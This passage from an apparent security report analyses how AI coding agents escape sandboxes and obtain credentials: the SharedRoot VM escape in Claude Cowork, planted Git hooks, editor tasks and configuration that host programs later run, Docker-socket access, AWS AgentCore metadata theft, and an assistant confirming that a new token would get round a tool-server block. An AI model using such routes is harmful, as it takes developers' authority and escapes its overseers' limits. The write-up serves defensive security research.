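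Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes a flaw in Docker's copy command on a Mac, where containers run in a virtual machine but the copy command runs on the Mac itself. The command followed a link supplied by a malicious container and interpreted the target as a location on the Mac, so it could overwrite files outside the folder the user had chosen. The container did not have to break out of the virtual machine. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes a similar flaw, dated November 2026, in the separate copy command for agent sandboxes. Links can therefore be a risk even when no folder is mounted, if the user later copies files out with an unsafe program.

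Even a program that resolves paths correctly can open the wrong file if it uses the path again after checking it. Suppose a host program resolves a path, finds that it leads to a file in the workspace, and then opens the file by name. The guest can also write to the workspace, so it may change what the name refers to between the check and the open. The program then opens a file it never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

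Docker Sandboxes had such a flaw in a relay that connects guest programs to sockets, the local connection points for services on the host. The relay checked that a socket was in an authorized workspace and later connected to it by pathname. A malicious guest could redirect the connection to a socket elsewhere on the host and use the service behind it. The flaw's severity score was 8.7 out of 10.

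A related mistake in Docker's virtio-fs file server for macOS scored 9.4. The server stored a file's path and later used it to reopen the file, although the guest could have changed where the path led. This let a guest read or change any host file available to the user who ran the virtual machine. Docker promises in its documentation that a sandbox does not follow links out of the workspace, but both flaws, published on 15 September 2026, broke that rule. They enlarged D in the formula without the developer sharing another folder.

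The usual repair is to stop relying on the name. A program opens the permitted folder once and receives a handle, which remains valid if someone renames or replaces the path. Like Hardy's capability, the handle refers to the folder itself. The program then performs each file operation through the handle and refuses links that lead outside the folder. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41568* describes this kind of repair for another flaw in Docker's copy command.

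Hard links need a different remedy because a hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target for a program to resolve. If a file in the workspace also has a name outside it, an agent's edits appear under both names. Docker acknowledges that its filesystem rules do not prevent this because they examine only the workspace path. An agent cannot normally create a hard link to a host file outside the share, so the danger comes mainly from existing links. Some package managers create them to save disk space, so an edit to one project's copy of a library could affect other projects too. Clone mode prevents such edits because the original folder is read-only.

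### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork shared far more of the Mac with its guest virtual machine than the user had selected, and relied on the guest to hide the rest. SharedRoot, the attack on Cowork that Accomplish AI disclosed on 23 July 2026, therefore did not require a flaw in the hypervisor or a faulty path check.

The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) gives Accomplish's account of the design. Each Cowork session ran in the virtual machine as a temporary, unprivileged user, and a root service gave this user access to the folders the person had connected. However, the virtual machine had write access to the Mac's entire filesystem through a share mounted where only guest root could see it. This design may have been convenient because the service could add folders during a session without changing the virtual machine's configuration, but the published accounts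 do not give Anthropic's reason for it.

The researchers used a known Linux kernel flaw to gain root access in the guest. They could then read and write files across the Mac with the logged-in user's permissions, including any SSH keys and cloud credentials stored there, so their access was no longer limited to the shared folder. Oren Yomtov, the principal researcher, says the team had connected one folder and sent one short message, and that no permission prompt appeared.

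Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that apart from Cowork's two mounted folders "nothing else on the host is visible". If the share already existed in May, this was true for the session user but false for guest root. Outsiders could easily have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, because a session user can't see a mount that is visible only to root. In January, Willison noticed that Cowork was working in what looked like a mounted folder, and inferred that it should not be able to reach anything outside its sandbox.

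The evidence for the attack is a demonstration that its discoverers ran on their own Mac. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports no confirmed use by criminals and notes that the researchers did not establish whether the attack works on Windows. Accomplish's figure of about 500,000 affected macOS users is its own estimate of how many people ran local sessions, and does not measure how many had files taken.

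Anthropic closed Accomplish's report as "informative" without issuing a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the attack depended on a vulnerability in Linux, not in Cowork, and that adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. This is true of this attack, which requires a way to gain guest root. Yomtov replies that similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of the Linux kernel, so a virtual machine will often be exposed to one that its vendor has not yet patched.

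Yomtov has the better argument about the design. In its May post, Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A kernel patch makes an intruder less likely to gain guest root, but one who does could still reach the whole Mac. Sharing only the connected folders would limit the damage from the next kernel flaw as well. SOCRadar also regards the broad mount as the most consequential part of the design.

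Accomplish recommends narrowing the share, or at least making it read-only. The second option is much weaker. A read-only share of the whole disk would stop an intruder from changing the user's programs and startup files, but the intruder could still read the SSH keys.

News reports disagreed about whether Anthropic had fixed SharedRoot, partly because they referred to different changes. The Hacker News mentions users affected before a patch, but also says that Anthropic issued no fix and that people running Cowork locally were still exposed. The Next Web calls the issue "addressed" but says local users are exposed unless they tighten their configurations. Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine* reports that Linux developers had patched the kernel flaw in mid-June and that Anthropic released no specific patch for Cowork. That Linux patch protects Cowork's virtual machine only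 after Anthropic supplies a version with the corrected kernel. The new version of Cowork also ran tasks on Anthropic's servers by default, which avoids the local escape route. None of these reports says that Anthropic narrowed the share on the Mac.

By October 2026, local sessions remained available only to existing desktop installations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. On the Pro and Max plans, they were limited to tasks started on the device before 6 October. The overview describes the local virtual machine as isolated by the hypervisor, but it does not mention SharedRoot or specify how much of the Mac's filesystem is shared with the machine. Companies that still use local sessions should therefore check the guest's kernel version and ask Anthropic about the shared filesystem.

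When a cloud session needs a local file, the desktop application allows access only to folders the user has connected and checks the user's permissions before each operation. The file's contents then go to Anthropic's servers for processing. The user's disk is not mounted in the cloud sandbox, so an intruder with root access there could not read it directly. The desktop application's path checks would still have to keep the intruder out of folders the user has not connected.

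## When trusted host programs act on what the agent writes

A sandboxed agent can affect the host without leaving the folder it shares with the developer. It writes a permitted file there, and a program outside the sandbox later reads the file and runs a command it contains or names. The command runs with the developer's authority. This can happen even when the hypervisor and path checks work perfectly, because they control where the agent writes, not what other programs do with the file.

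Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) conclude in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that an agent's blast radius includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. They work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors these handovers from agent to host, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from how developers' tools work.

### Files that start programs

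A project folder contains many files that can cause programs to run, mostly because developers want automatic setup. Git runs hook scripts, for example before it records a commit, and its configuration can name other helper programs. Editors store tasks, which are commands for jobs such as compiling the code. A continuous-integration (CI) service follows a workflow file in the repository to build and test proposed changes on a server.

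| What the agent writes | What executes it | When | With which credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git hooks and configuration | Git, started by the developer or the editor | At the next commit, comparison or status check | The developer's |
| Editor tasks | The editor | When the developer starts the task, or on opening the folder if automatic tasks are on | The developer's |
| Agent settings | The part of the agent program that runs hooks | At start-up or at the end of the agent's turn | The developer's |
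| Build scripts and tests | The developer's shell | When the developer next builds or tests on the host | The developer's, including keys in the environment |
| Dependency files | A package manager or an editor extension | At the next installation, or when the editor looks for installed languages | The developer's |
| CI workflows | A build server | When someone pushes a branch or opens a pull request | The build's own token and any secrets the repository gives it |

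If the developer in the running example runs the repaired test on the host, the test code can use everything in the developer's account, including the SSH connection and private files that the virtual machine kept from the agent. Deleting the virtual machine first doesn't prevent this, because the test file is already on the host. If a build server runs the test instead, the code can't get the developer's keys from it, but may be able to use a deployment key that the developer never had.

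### Pillar Security's seven findings

On 20 July 2026, Pillar published seven findings about Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or accept as safe.

Cursor could read hook settings in the format used by Claude Code, a competing product. It ran these hooks at the end of the agent's turn, outside the sandbox and without a dedicated approval, even though the agent could write the settings file. Cohen (2026) argues in *The hook was already in the workspace* that the mistake arose because compatibility features are easy to treat as harmless while the product's own settings get the attention. Cursor rated the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 and fixed it in version 3.0.0. According to the National Vulnerability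 Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the settings could also arrive with a malicious project.

Cursor's designers had recognised the danger of Git's configuration file, and the sandbox blocked writes to its usual location. But the rule covered only that path, and Git can store a repository's configuration elsewhere. Cursor's Git extension found new repositories automatically and ran Git on them outside the sandbox. Cohen (2026) writes in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that the rule protected a filename rather than what the filename represented. Cursor also fixed this in version 3.0.0.

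Another Cursor flaw involved Python virtual environments, which are project folders with their own Python program and libraries. The agent could replace the Python program in such a folder, and an extension outside the sandbox would then run it to check its version. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that blocking the usual folder names would not have worked, because the extension identifies these environments by their contents and the folder can have any name. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* lists Cursor for macOS before version 3.1.2 as affected.

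Antigravity stopped the agent's file tools from writing to a list of sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but the list omitted the file that defines tasks, so an agent could add a task that ran when the user next opened the project. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) argues that adding this file to the list would only help until another omission was found. A list of permitted files would be safer, but it would interrupt ordinary work and still control only what the agent writes. Lisichkin wants the editor to stop automatically running configuration that an agent wrote.

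Pillar's other Antigravity finding concerned a sandbox profile that allowed every operation it did not explicitly forbid, so some macOS features that could start programs outside the sandbox remained available. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends denying access by default.

Codex had a list of "safe" commands that skipped both the sandbox and the approval prompt. One was a Git command that normally only displays information but can write to a file when run with certain options. An injected instruction could make Codex use it to add a command to the repository's Git configuration. That command would run when the developer next compared versions of the code, as developers often do to review an agent's work. Fogel (2026) reports in *GitPwned* that OpenAI received the finding on 7 January, released a fix in version 0.95.0 on 4 February and later paid a bounty.

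Bugcrowd, which screens such reports for OpenAI, at first could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the surrounding software has to limit the damage when it complies. This is a sound rule for designers, but the demonstrations show only what happens once a model complies, not how often a current model would.

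Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch them, and argues that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use these tools. That objection is reasonable for the task file, since developers routinely open other people's projects and restart their editors. Even if Google is right that an attack is less likely, a successful one would still have the user's full authority. The Next Web also reports that three vendors patched their products, whereas Pillar's posts report fixes only from Cursor and OpenAI.

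### The Docker socket

An agent can also get a host program to act for it by sending a request, without leaving a file behind. The Docker Engine takes requests through a socket and can start a container with access to any folder on the host. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the Engine normally runs as root on Linux, so control of the socket amounts to root access to the host. Docker's documentation advises letting only trusted users control the Engine. The Engine is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone to open a folder or run a test.

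In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) tested Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI on macOS. All three sandboxes denied operations by default and limited the agent's writes to the workspace and temporary folders. With network access on, the agent could still reach Docker's socket. On a Mac, Docker can share the user's files with the virtual machine that runs its containers, so the agent could use Docker to read and change the user's entire home folder. The sandbox rules applied to the agent's own process but not to Docker.

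Cursor agreed that this was a flaw, rated its severity high and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenAI argued that the problem depends on the user's configuration and environment. It says that in Codex's current permission model, a proxy blocks access to any socket that the active profile does not explicitly allow. The Gemini CLI team said that this was not a bug because its documentation describes the risks.

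Lisichkin replies that people should judge a sandbox by the services it can reach as well as the system calls it blocks, particularly as so many developers have Docker installed. OpenAI's case is reasonable when its proxy is in force and the user has not allowed the socket, but weaker for the configuration Lisichkin tested, in which the user had only turned on network access. macOS treats a connection to the socket as a network operation, so a user who turned on network access to let the agent download a package could also have given it access to the home folder. Gemini CLI's documentation may warn people who read it, but the agent still has the access.

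The developer of AI-Jail, a sandbox tool, responded to the same problem by turning Docker access off by default, with an explicit warning. Users who need containers for their work will presumably turn it on, which leaves them with little protection. Docker Sandboxes avoids this choice between containers and protection by running a separate Docker Engine inside the agent's virtual machine.

### Settings that took effect before the user accepted the folder

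Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that could let code run before the user answered. In the simplest case, a developer cloned a repository to review a pull request, and the repository's settings file contained an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, so it ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

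Each fix makes Claude Code wait for the user to accept the folder before reading or executing the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as cautiously as a request from the internet.

Waiting for the answer does not help if the folder's contents change afterwards. Check Point Research found in 2025 that Codex tied approval to a configuration file's location rather than its contents, so somebody could later replace a harmless entry with a malicious command without triggering another prompt. An agent with write access could make the same change during its first task. A program could prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the approved file and asking again whenever the file changes. However, this would add more prompts, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of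 the prompts they saw.

The GitSpawn findings, which Manifold Security published on 1 September 2026, show how the problem can recur in code that designers consider routine. Coding agents often run a Git status check to see what has changed in a repository. The repository's configuration can name a helper program, which Git may then run outside the agent's sandbox. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* counts eight findings in seven agents, four of them still unpatched on the day of publication. OpenAI fixed its flaw in Codex 0.131.0. Anthropic patched one path in Claude Code within three days of the report, but Manifold found another still open in a later version.

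GitSpawn requires a hostile repository to arrive as a copied folder, for example in a zip file or on a USB stick, because cloning does not copy the original's Git configuration. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* repeats Manifold's advice to inspect the Git configuration of such a folder before running an agent in it. A writable mount largely removes the protection that cloning gives, since the agent in the guest can edit the configuration of a repository already on the host.

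Since 2022, Git has had an optional setting that protects against a related attack. In grith's test on one version of Git, the setting did not stop this attack, but disabling the helper each time Git ran did. grith sells a rival defence, but its test is easy to repeat. An agent's developers can disable the helper for the agent's calls to Git. The user's editor and terminal need the same change separately.

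### NVIDIA's controls and their limits

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, had addressed much of this before Pillar published. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, listed under 30 January 2026 on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page, sets out three required controls and six recommended ones. Some of these controls do much more than others to stop the delayed route.

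| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Effect on delayed execution |
|---|---|---|
| Network access only to approved destinations | Required | Limits traffic from the sandbox, but not from a host program that runs the agent's file |
| No writes outside the workspace | Required | Protects shell startup files and programs that other projects use |
| No writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Required | Blocks planted hooks, agent settings and tool-server commands |
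| No reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides keys from the agent, but not from host programs |
| The whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox | Recommended | Applies the sandbox's rules to hooks, tasks and extensions |
| A separate kernel for the sandbox | Recommended | Little, if the host later runs files from a shared folder |
| Fresh approval for every exception | Recommended | Prevents an old approval from covering a new change |
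| Only the secrets that the task needs | Recommended | Little, if host programs still inherit the developer's keys |
| Regular deletion or rebuilding of the sandbox | Recommended | Removes leftovers in the guest, but not in a writable mount |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the rules on file writes, because an application can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once that command starts another program. The rule for configuration files is unusually strict. The user must edit them by hand, and the agent may not change them even with the user's approval.

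This rule would have stopped Cursor's hook flaw, but it works only if the sandbox's designers know every file that counts as configuration. The failures in Antigravity's list and Cursor's Git rule show how hard that is. The rule also might not cover the Python program in a virtual environment, because that is an ordinary executable file.

Putting the whole editor in the sandbox would have contained the Python program, the hooks, the tasks and the Git extension without anyone having to list them. Of the nine controls, it is probably the most valuable against delayed execution, although NVIDIA only recommends it. Cohen proposes the same remedy for hooks, which would then run under the same rules as the agent's other commands. This is less convenient because an editor without the developer's keys cannot push code or log in to a server. The developer will probably keep an unrestricted terminal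 open for those jobs, and any build script the agent has changed can still run there.

Host programs could also treat the agent's files differently from the developer's. Cohen and colleagues ask vendors to record whether the user, the repository or an agent created each file. This is harder with a shared folder, because the file server often saves the guest's files under the developer's user ID. The editor would need a separate record of what the agent wrote, which the guest must not be able to alter.

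Some files that start programs have to remain writable. The agent may need to change a build script or the list of dependencies to repair a test. NVIDIA's explanation of its rule focuses on agent settings, extensions and instruction files. It leaves inaccurate or manipulated output to the user, so someone has to review the agent's output.

### Reviewing the pull request

Suppose the agent has repaired the failing test, and the developer wants to review its work before any program on the host acts on it. With a writable mount, it may already be too late, because the editor's extensions can react as soon as a file appears. The usual Git comparison is also incomplete because it omits Git's own configuration and the folders Git ignores, which often include the Python environment. In the Codex case, running the comparison triggered the planted command.

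Docker's clone mode removes several of these problems. The developer fetches commits, which don't contain the private clone's hooks or Git configuration, and files that Git ignores stay in the guest. The commits can still contain editor tasks, agent settings, build scripts and workflows, so the developer should look through the list of changed files before checking out the branch. This can be done with Git or on GitHub's website, which displays the files without running them.

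The repair should mostly change the test and the code it tests. It doesn't need a new editor task or agent hook, so the developer can reject one without working out what it does. Accepting one could also expose colleagues, because a poisoned hook in a repository can affect everyone who clones it, as NVIDIA points out. A changed build script or dependency list may be legitimate, so it needs a closer reading. Even after the review, running the test in the sandbox first is safer, because a reviewer can miss a harmful line.

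Reviewers also get tired. A contributor to Docker's blog admits to having reviewed outcomes but not the changes themselves, and calls this "a prayer" and not a security model. A separate warning for files that can start programs would give people less to read. Cohen suggests that the approval for a hook should name both the command and the file it came from, so that developers would at least know what they are being asked to approve.

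When the agent pushes its branch to GitHub, a workflow can start immediately on the build server. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from pull requests that come from forks, but the agent's branch is in the repository itself, so an agent that can edit the workflow could have the server run its commands with those secrets. Branch protection can require a review before the merge, but that is too late to stop a build that starts with the push. The agent's token should therefore not permit changes to workflow files, and a person should approve any such change separately.

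Even a protected workflow file will run a test the agent has changed, and that test can read any secret available to its job. If the build server also runs a coding agent on the branch, the project's agent settings may take effect there. Check Point Research warns that this kind of compromise could spread from build servers into the software they produce. The job that tests the agent's branch should therefore have no deployment keys or other valuable secrets. A separate job can receive them after a person has reviewed and merged the change.

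## How keys and tokens reach an agent

Somebody decides to give a build server its secrets, but an agent receives many of its credentials without such a decision, because a tool passes them on for convenience.

### Copying a credential and requesting its use

An agent that can read a bearer token can copy it. The copy usually works from any computer until the token expires or someone revokes it. A program outside the sandbox keeps other credentials and uses them when the agent asks. The agent can act with those credentials only while it can reach that program.

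If the agent in the running example copies the developer's 90-day GitHub token during a one-hour job on the first day, anyone who obtains the copy could use it for almost 90 days after the job ends. A forwarded connection to the developer's SSH agent stops working as soon as the developer closes it. During that hour, though, the connection could allow more damage than the token, because anyone using it can log in to every server that accepts the developer's keys. An intruder who logs in to a server for even one minute may be able to add a login key there and keep access after the connection closes.

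### Environment variables and configuration files

Any command can read the environment, so the agent can copy a secret kept there. Claude Code's sandbox does not prevent this by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), and hooks, local tool servers and helper commands also inherit the secrets. Users can list the variables and files that the sandbox should protect, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials. The handbook also describes a filter that recognises credentials by their names or the format of their values. It leaves GitHub tokens in place, so it would not remove the one in the example.

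*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the agent loop remove environment variables with secret-like names, and always its own model key, before it starts a command. A tool that needs a token should receive it through explicit approval. To test the filter, developers can add a dummy variable for each name pattern and check that commands cannot read it. However, the filter may miss a password in a variable such as DATABASE_URL, whose name does not suggest a secret. Developers can avoid this problem by starting with an empty environment and adding only what the task needs, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

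Configuration files are harder to hide because tools may need to read them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* distinguishes secrets in fixed places, such as SSH keys and cloud logins, from secrets in project files such as .env. It recommends hiding login keys from every tool. Hiding .env may stop the project's tests, while leaving it readable exposes it to an agent that follows injected instructions. Some files mix secrets with ordinary settings. If a sandbox hides Git's global configuration, for example, every Git command fails. The sandbox can instead hide only the credentials in such a file, or leave it readable and block changes to it.

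Users have asked for such controls. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints about coding agents, including reports that Codex could not exclude .env files and SSH keys from what it read. One user said Codex ignored both written instructions and Git's ignore list. These are individual reports and may describe older versions.

An agent can also expose secrets while following a project's instructions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* recounts a case from NordLayer, which sells software for monitoring AI use. A project's instructions directed a coding assistant to a file that contained an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an external AI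 service each time. In a fresh copy of the project without the file, it printed every environment variable instead.

A company with a product to sell reported this single case, but the cause is ordinary. Keeping the GitLab token in a separate file would have protected the secrets it was stored with, but not those in the environment. Goel adds that an agent can expose a secret without opening any file, for instance when a failing build tool prints an API key in its error log. In all these cases, the owner has to replace the secret, because deleting the file or closing the session does not end access. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends revoking a secret as soon as it reaches a transcript, commit or log.

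### Git credential helpers and an editor's remote connection

When a Git server requires a login, Git can get the password or token from a credential helper. The helper often keeps this secret in the operating system's keychain, so no readable file contains it. But the helper gives the secret to the program that requests it, and an agent that can run Git can usually request it too. Disconnecting the helper prevents further requests but does not affect a token that the agent has already copied.

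*If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* describes how a helper gave an agent more access than its user had chosen. In early 2026, a developer ran OpenClaw continuously on a small Raspberry Pi computer and gave it a GitHub token for one repository. The developer also connected to the Pi from the VS Code editor to write and debug programs, with SSH agent forwarding off.

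VS Code's remote connection nevertheless made a Git credential helper available on the Pi, which the developer attributes to being signed in to GitHub Copilot. The helper accepted requests through a socket open to any process with the developer's user ID, including a terminal session that OpenClaw controlled. The developer asked OpenClaw twice to clone an unrelated private repository. The first attempt, with VS Code disconnected, failed, and the second, with it connected, succeeded. Nobody changed the agent's token or settings between the attempts.

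The test is small but convincing, because the failed attempt produced an error naming the missing socket. It showed that OpenClaw could use the broader access, but did not test whether it could copy the credential. A helper of this kind normally returns the credential. If this one does, disconnecting VS Code would close the socket but would not invalidate any copy OpenClaw had made.

The author suggests signing out of Copilot on machines that run agents, or keeping agents and development work on separate machines. Opening a fresh editor window helps less, because the socket still exists while the editor is connected. NVIDIA recommends running the programs an agent starts under their own user account where possible. That would also have helped here, because the kernel could then have blocked the agent from accessing the developer's socket, as long as the agent could not become root.

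### Forwarded SSH agents

SSH agent forwarding lets a program on a remote machine or in a guest use the developer's keys without receiving them. Under the protocol specified in *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026), the program requests a list of public keys from the SSH agent. It then selects a key and sends the SSH agent the data that the server requires to be signed. The SSH agent signs the data with the matching private key and returns only the signature, which the server accepts as proof of identity.

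The AI agent therefore cannot copy the private key, but it can request signatures made with it. *Safer SSH agent forwarding* quotes the OpenSSH manual's warning that anyone who can bypass file permissions on the remote machine can use the forwarded connection. Root in the guest can bypass those permissions, so giving the socket to another guest user would not protect it from root.

Access ends when the developer closes the connection or removes the keys from the SSH agent. The protocol also lets a user give a key a lifetime in seconds or require confirmation of each use. Miller notes in *SSH agent restriction* that people seldom use these options and that an attacker could get a request approved by sending it when the user expects one. At the time, the confirmation window did not show the destination or the path the request had taken.

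OpenSSH 8.9 introduced limits on which servers a key can be used to log in to. The SSH agent checks the server's identity in the data it is asked to sign, so a compromised guest cannot redirect the login to an unlisted server. The guest can still use the key on any server the developer has allowed through that guest. The limits identify servers and login names rather than repositories, and all GitHub users log in over SSH as "git". Restricting a key to GitHub would therefore keep an AI agent off the developer's other servers but still give it access to every repository the key can open.

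### Browser sessions

After a user logs in, a website usually stores a session cookie in the browser, which sends it with later requests. The cookie works like a bearer token. An agent that controls the browser can act as the user without seeing the cookie, and an agent that can read the browser's stored data may be able to copy it. Closing the window may not end the session on the website, but logging out normally does. Giving the agent a separate browser profile without any logins keeps the user's sessions away from it.

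A browser can also expose credentials stored elsewhere on the computer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports on tests by Forever Security. A malicious local page opened in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop could read files across the disk, including SSH keys, .env files and tokens for publishing software packages. Codex had no folder limit, while VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page to its project folder but did not apply that limit to background scripts the page started.

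Codex and VS Code had no fix on 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because users must first agree to trust the project, although Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever replies that everyone agrees because the tools are unusable otherwise. His objection is reasonable, since a user can trust a project enough to work on it without trusting it with every key on the disk. A page that reads these files can copy the keys, so they would remain exposed after the browser is closed.

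### Cloud metadata and AWS AgentCore

Programs on a cloud provider's computers often need the provider's other services. The provider runs a metadata service that programs can reach from inside each machine, so that permanent keys don't have to be stored there. The service gives them temporary credentials for a role, which is a set of permissions the customer has assigned to the machine. Any code on the machine can request and copy these credentials. A copy works until the credentials expire, and code still running on the machine can request new ones.

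Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, includes a code interpreter that executes the agents' code in a Firecracker microVM. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* found no credentials configured in the default interpreter, but customers can create their own interpreters and give them roles. AWS offered a network setting called sandbox mode, which it described as completely isolated from external networks.

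Code in this mode could still use S3, AWS's file storage service. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* treats this as evidence that the role's credentials were available inside the microVM, and the researchers obtained them from the metadata service. An AWS filter rejected code containing the service's address, but it checked the text of the code rather than the request the code made. The researchers then used the credentials outside the sandbox to call AWS services that the interpreter could not reach.

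Sandbox mode also allowed DNS lookups, which find the network address for a domain name. A domain's owner can run the server that answers lookups for it, so code in a sandbox can send data to that server by including the data in the names it looks up. Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 and the security company BeyondTrust (2026) both sent data out this way, and BeyondTrust also sent commands back in the replies. BeyondTrust reported the problem in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the route in mid-April.

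AWS told Sonrai Security that access to the metadata service was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* now warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials, whatever the network mode. This fairly describes the design, because code that calls S3 needs credentials unless something outside the microVM signs its requests. But AWS had originally promised much stronger isolation, and Unit 42 reports that customers often attached powerful roles because they trusted that promise. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket (storage container) in the account and had full access to the account's stored secrets.

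Closing the DNS route did not stop code from obtaining the role's credentials. The interpreter returns its output to the caller, so a caller allowed to run code there can print the credentials and read them. In February 2026, AWS also began requiring a session token for metadata requests from newly deployed agents. That helps against an attacker who can only make an agent fetch a web address, but code inside the microVM can request the session token first.

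Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes how the same credentials became reachable again through AWS's Python software for AgentCore. A function for installing packages put the package name into a shell command without adequate checks, so a malicious name could run other commands. BeyondTrust bypassed AWS's first fix, and version 1.18.1 contains a second. The injected commands stayed isolated inside the microVM, but they could read the role's credentials there.

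BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS, so that the code has no credentials to copy. For code that does need AWS, AWS gives an example of a narrow role that allows only reading and writing files in one bucket. For predictable jobs, Sonrai suggests going further by writing a fixed function that the agent calls through a gateway. Logging of calls to the interpreter is off by default, so customers should also turn it on. Even with logging on, actions taken with stolen credentials appear under the interpreter's identity, so they can look like its normal work.

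### Daytona's authorization header

Daytona rents out sandboxes for running code. Its *Security Advisory* (2026) explains how customers' API credentials entered those sandboxes. A customer's software sent a credential in the authorization header, the part of a web request that proves who is asking. Daytona passed the credential to a process inside the sandbox, which kept it in memory. The default sandbox image let users become root without a password, so anyone with a shell in the sandbox could read the credential.

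A stolen credential had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, which typically included access to the organisation's other sandboxes. An agent could have used it to reach those sandboxes without escaping its own. Custom images without root access were not vulnerable to this attack.

Daytona received the report at 16:00 UTC on 9 April and had deployed a fix by 20:44. The company's proxy now removes the header before the request reaches the sandbox. This is better than removing root access alone, since the code in the sandbox did not need the credential. Daytona found no sign of theft but acknowledged that stolen credentials would have produced normal-looking logs. It told affected customers to replace their keys, because the fix could not invalidate any copies made earlier.

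### Tokens attached to tool servers

A tool server that connects an agent to an outside service, such as an issue tracker, usually needs a token for that service. If the server runs outside the agent's sandbox and the agent cannot read its settings, the agent can use the server's operations but cannot copy the token. If the token is in a settings file or environment variable that the agent can read, the agent can copy it and call the service directly, without the server's restrictions. Disconnecting the server ends the agent's requests through it, but the owner has to revoke the token to stop a copy from working.

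AgentCore keeps such tokens in a vault. AWS's *understanding agent identities* explains that each agent uses its identity to obtain a separate token that authorises access to the stored credentials. AWS can also pass on the user's identity, so that tools act with that user's limited credentials. A vault protects a token in storage, but an agent whose own code retrieves the token can still copy it.

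Restricting a tool server does not restrict a user's other ways into the same service. In another case that NordLayer gave TechRadar, a company's tool server appeared to block an assistant from pages in Confluence, a documentation system. An employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it would. To prevent this, the company would have had to limit token creation in Confluence itself.

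### Credentials in the running example

A developer might run the agent in a virtual machine, mount the repository, copy in the environment and forward the SSH connection. The program running the agent needs the model API key and the GitHub login, but *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues that neither should be visible to the agent. A component outside the sandbox can add them to the agent's requests.

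| Credential | Route into the sandbox | Can the agent copy it? | Scope | Lifetime | Does the task need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Environment variable | Yes | The token's permitted actions in 40 repositories | 90 days, unless revoked | Yes, for one branch and one pull request |
| Model API key | Environment variable | Yes | Model calls at the developer's expense | Until revoked | Only for the agent loop |
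| Cloud keys | Environment variables | Yes | Every action the keys permit | Until revoked or expired | No |
| Database password | The mounted .env file | Yes | The database account's permissions | Until changed | Perhaps, but a test database would do |
| Old cloud key | The mounted Git history | Yes | Whatever it still permits | Until revoked, if it still works | No |
| SSH login keys | Forwarded SSH agent | No, but it can request signatures | Every server that accepts the keys | Until the connection closes or the keys are removed | No, if GitHub accepts the token |

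## What agents have done with inherited access

Suppose the cloud keys in the running example leave the developer's computer during the job. The developer may have pasted in a prompt from somebody who wanted the keys. A stranger may have planted an instruction in a file that the agent read. The agent may have sent the keys to an outside debugging service, without being asked, while trying to fix the test. Or a malicious package may have started a coding agent already installed on the computer and given it a prompt.

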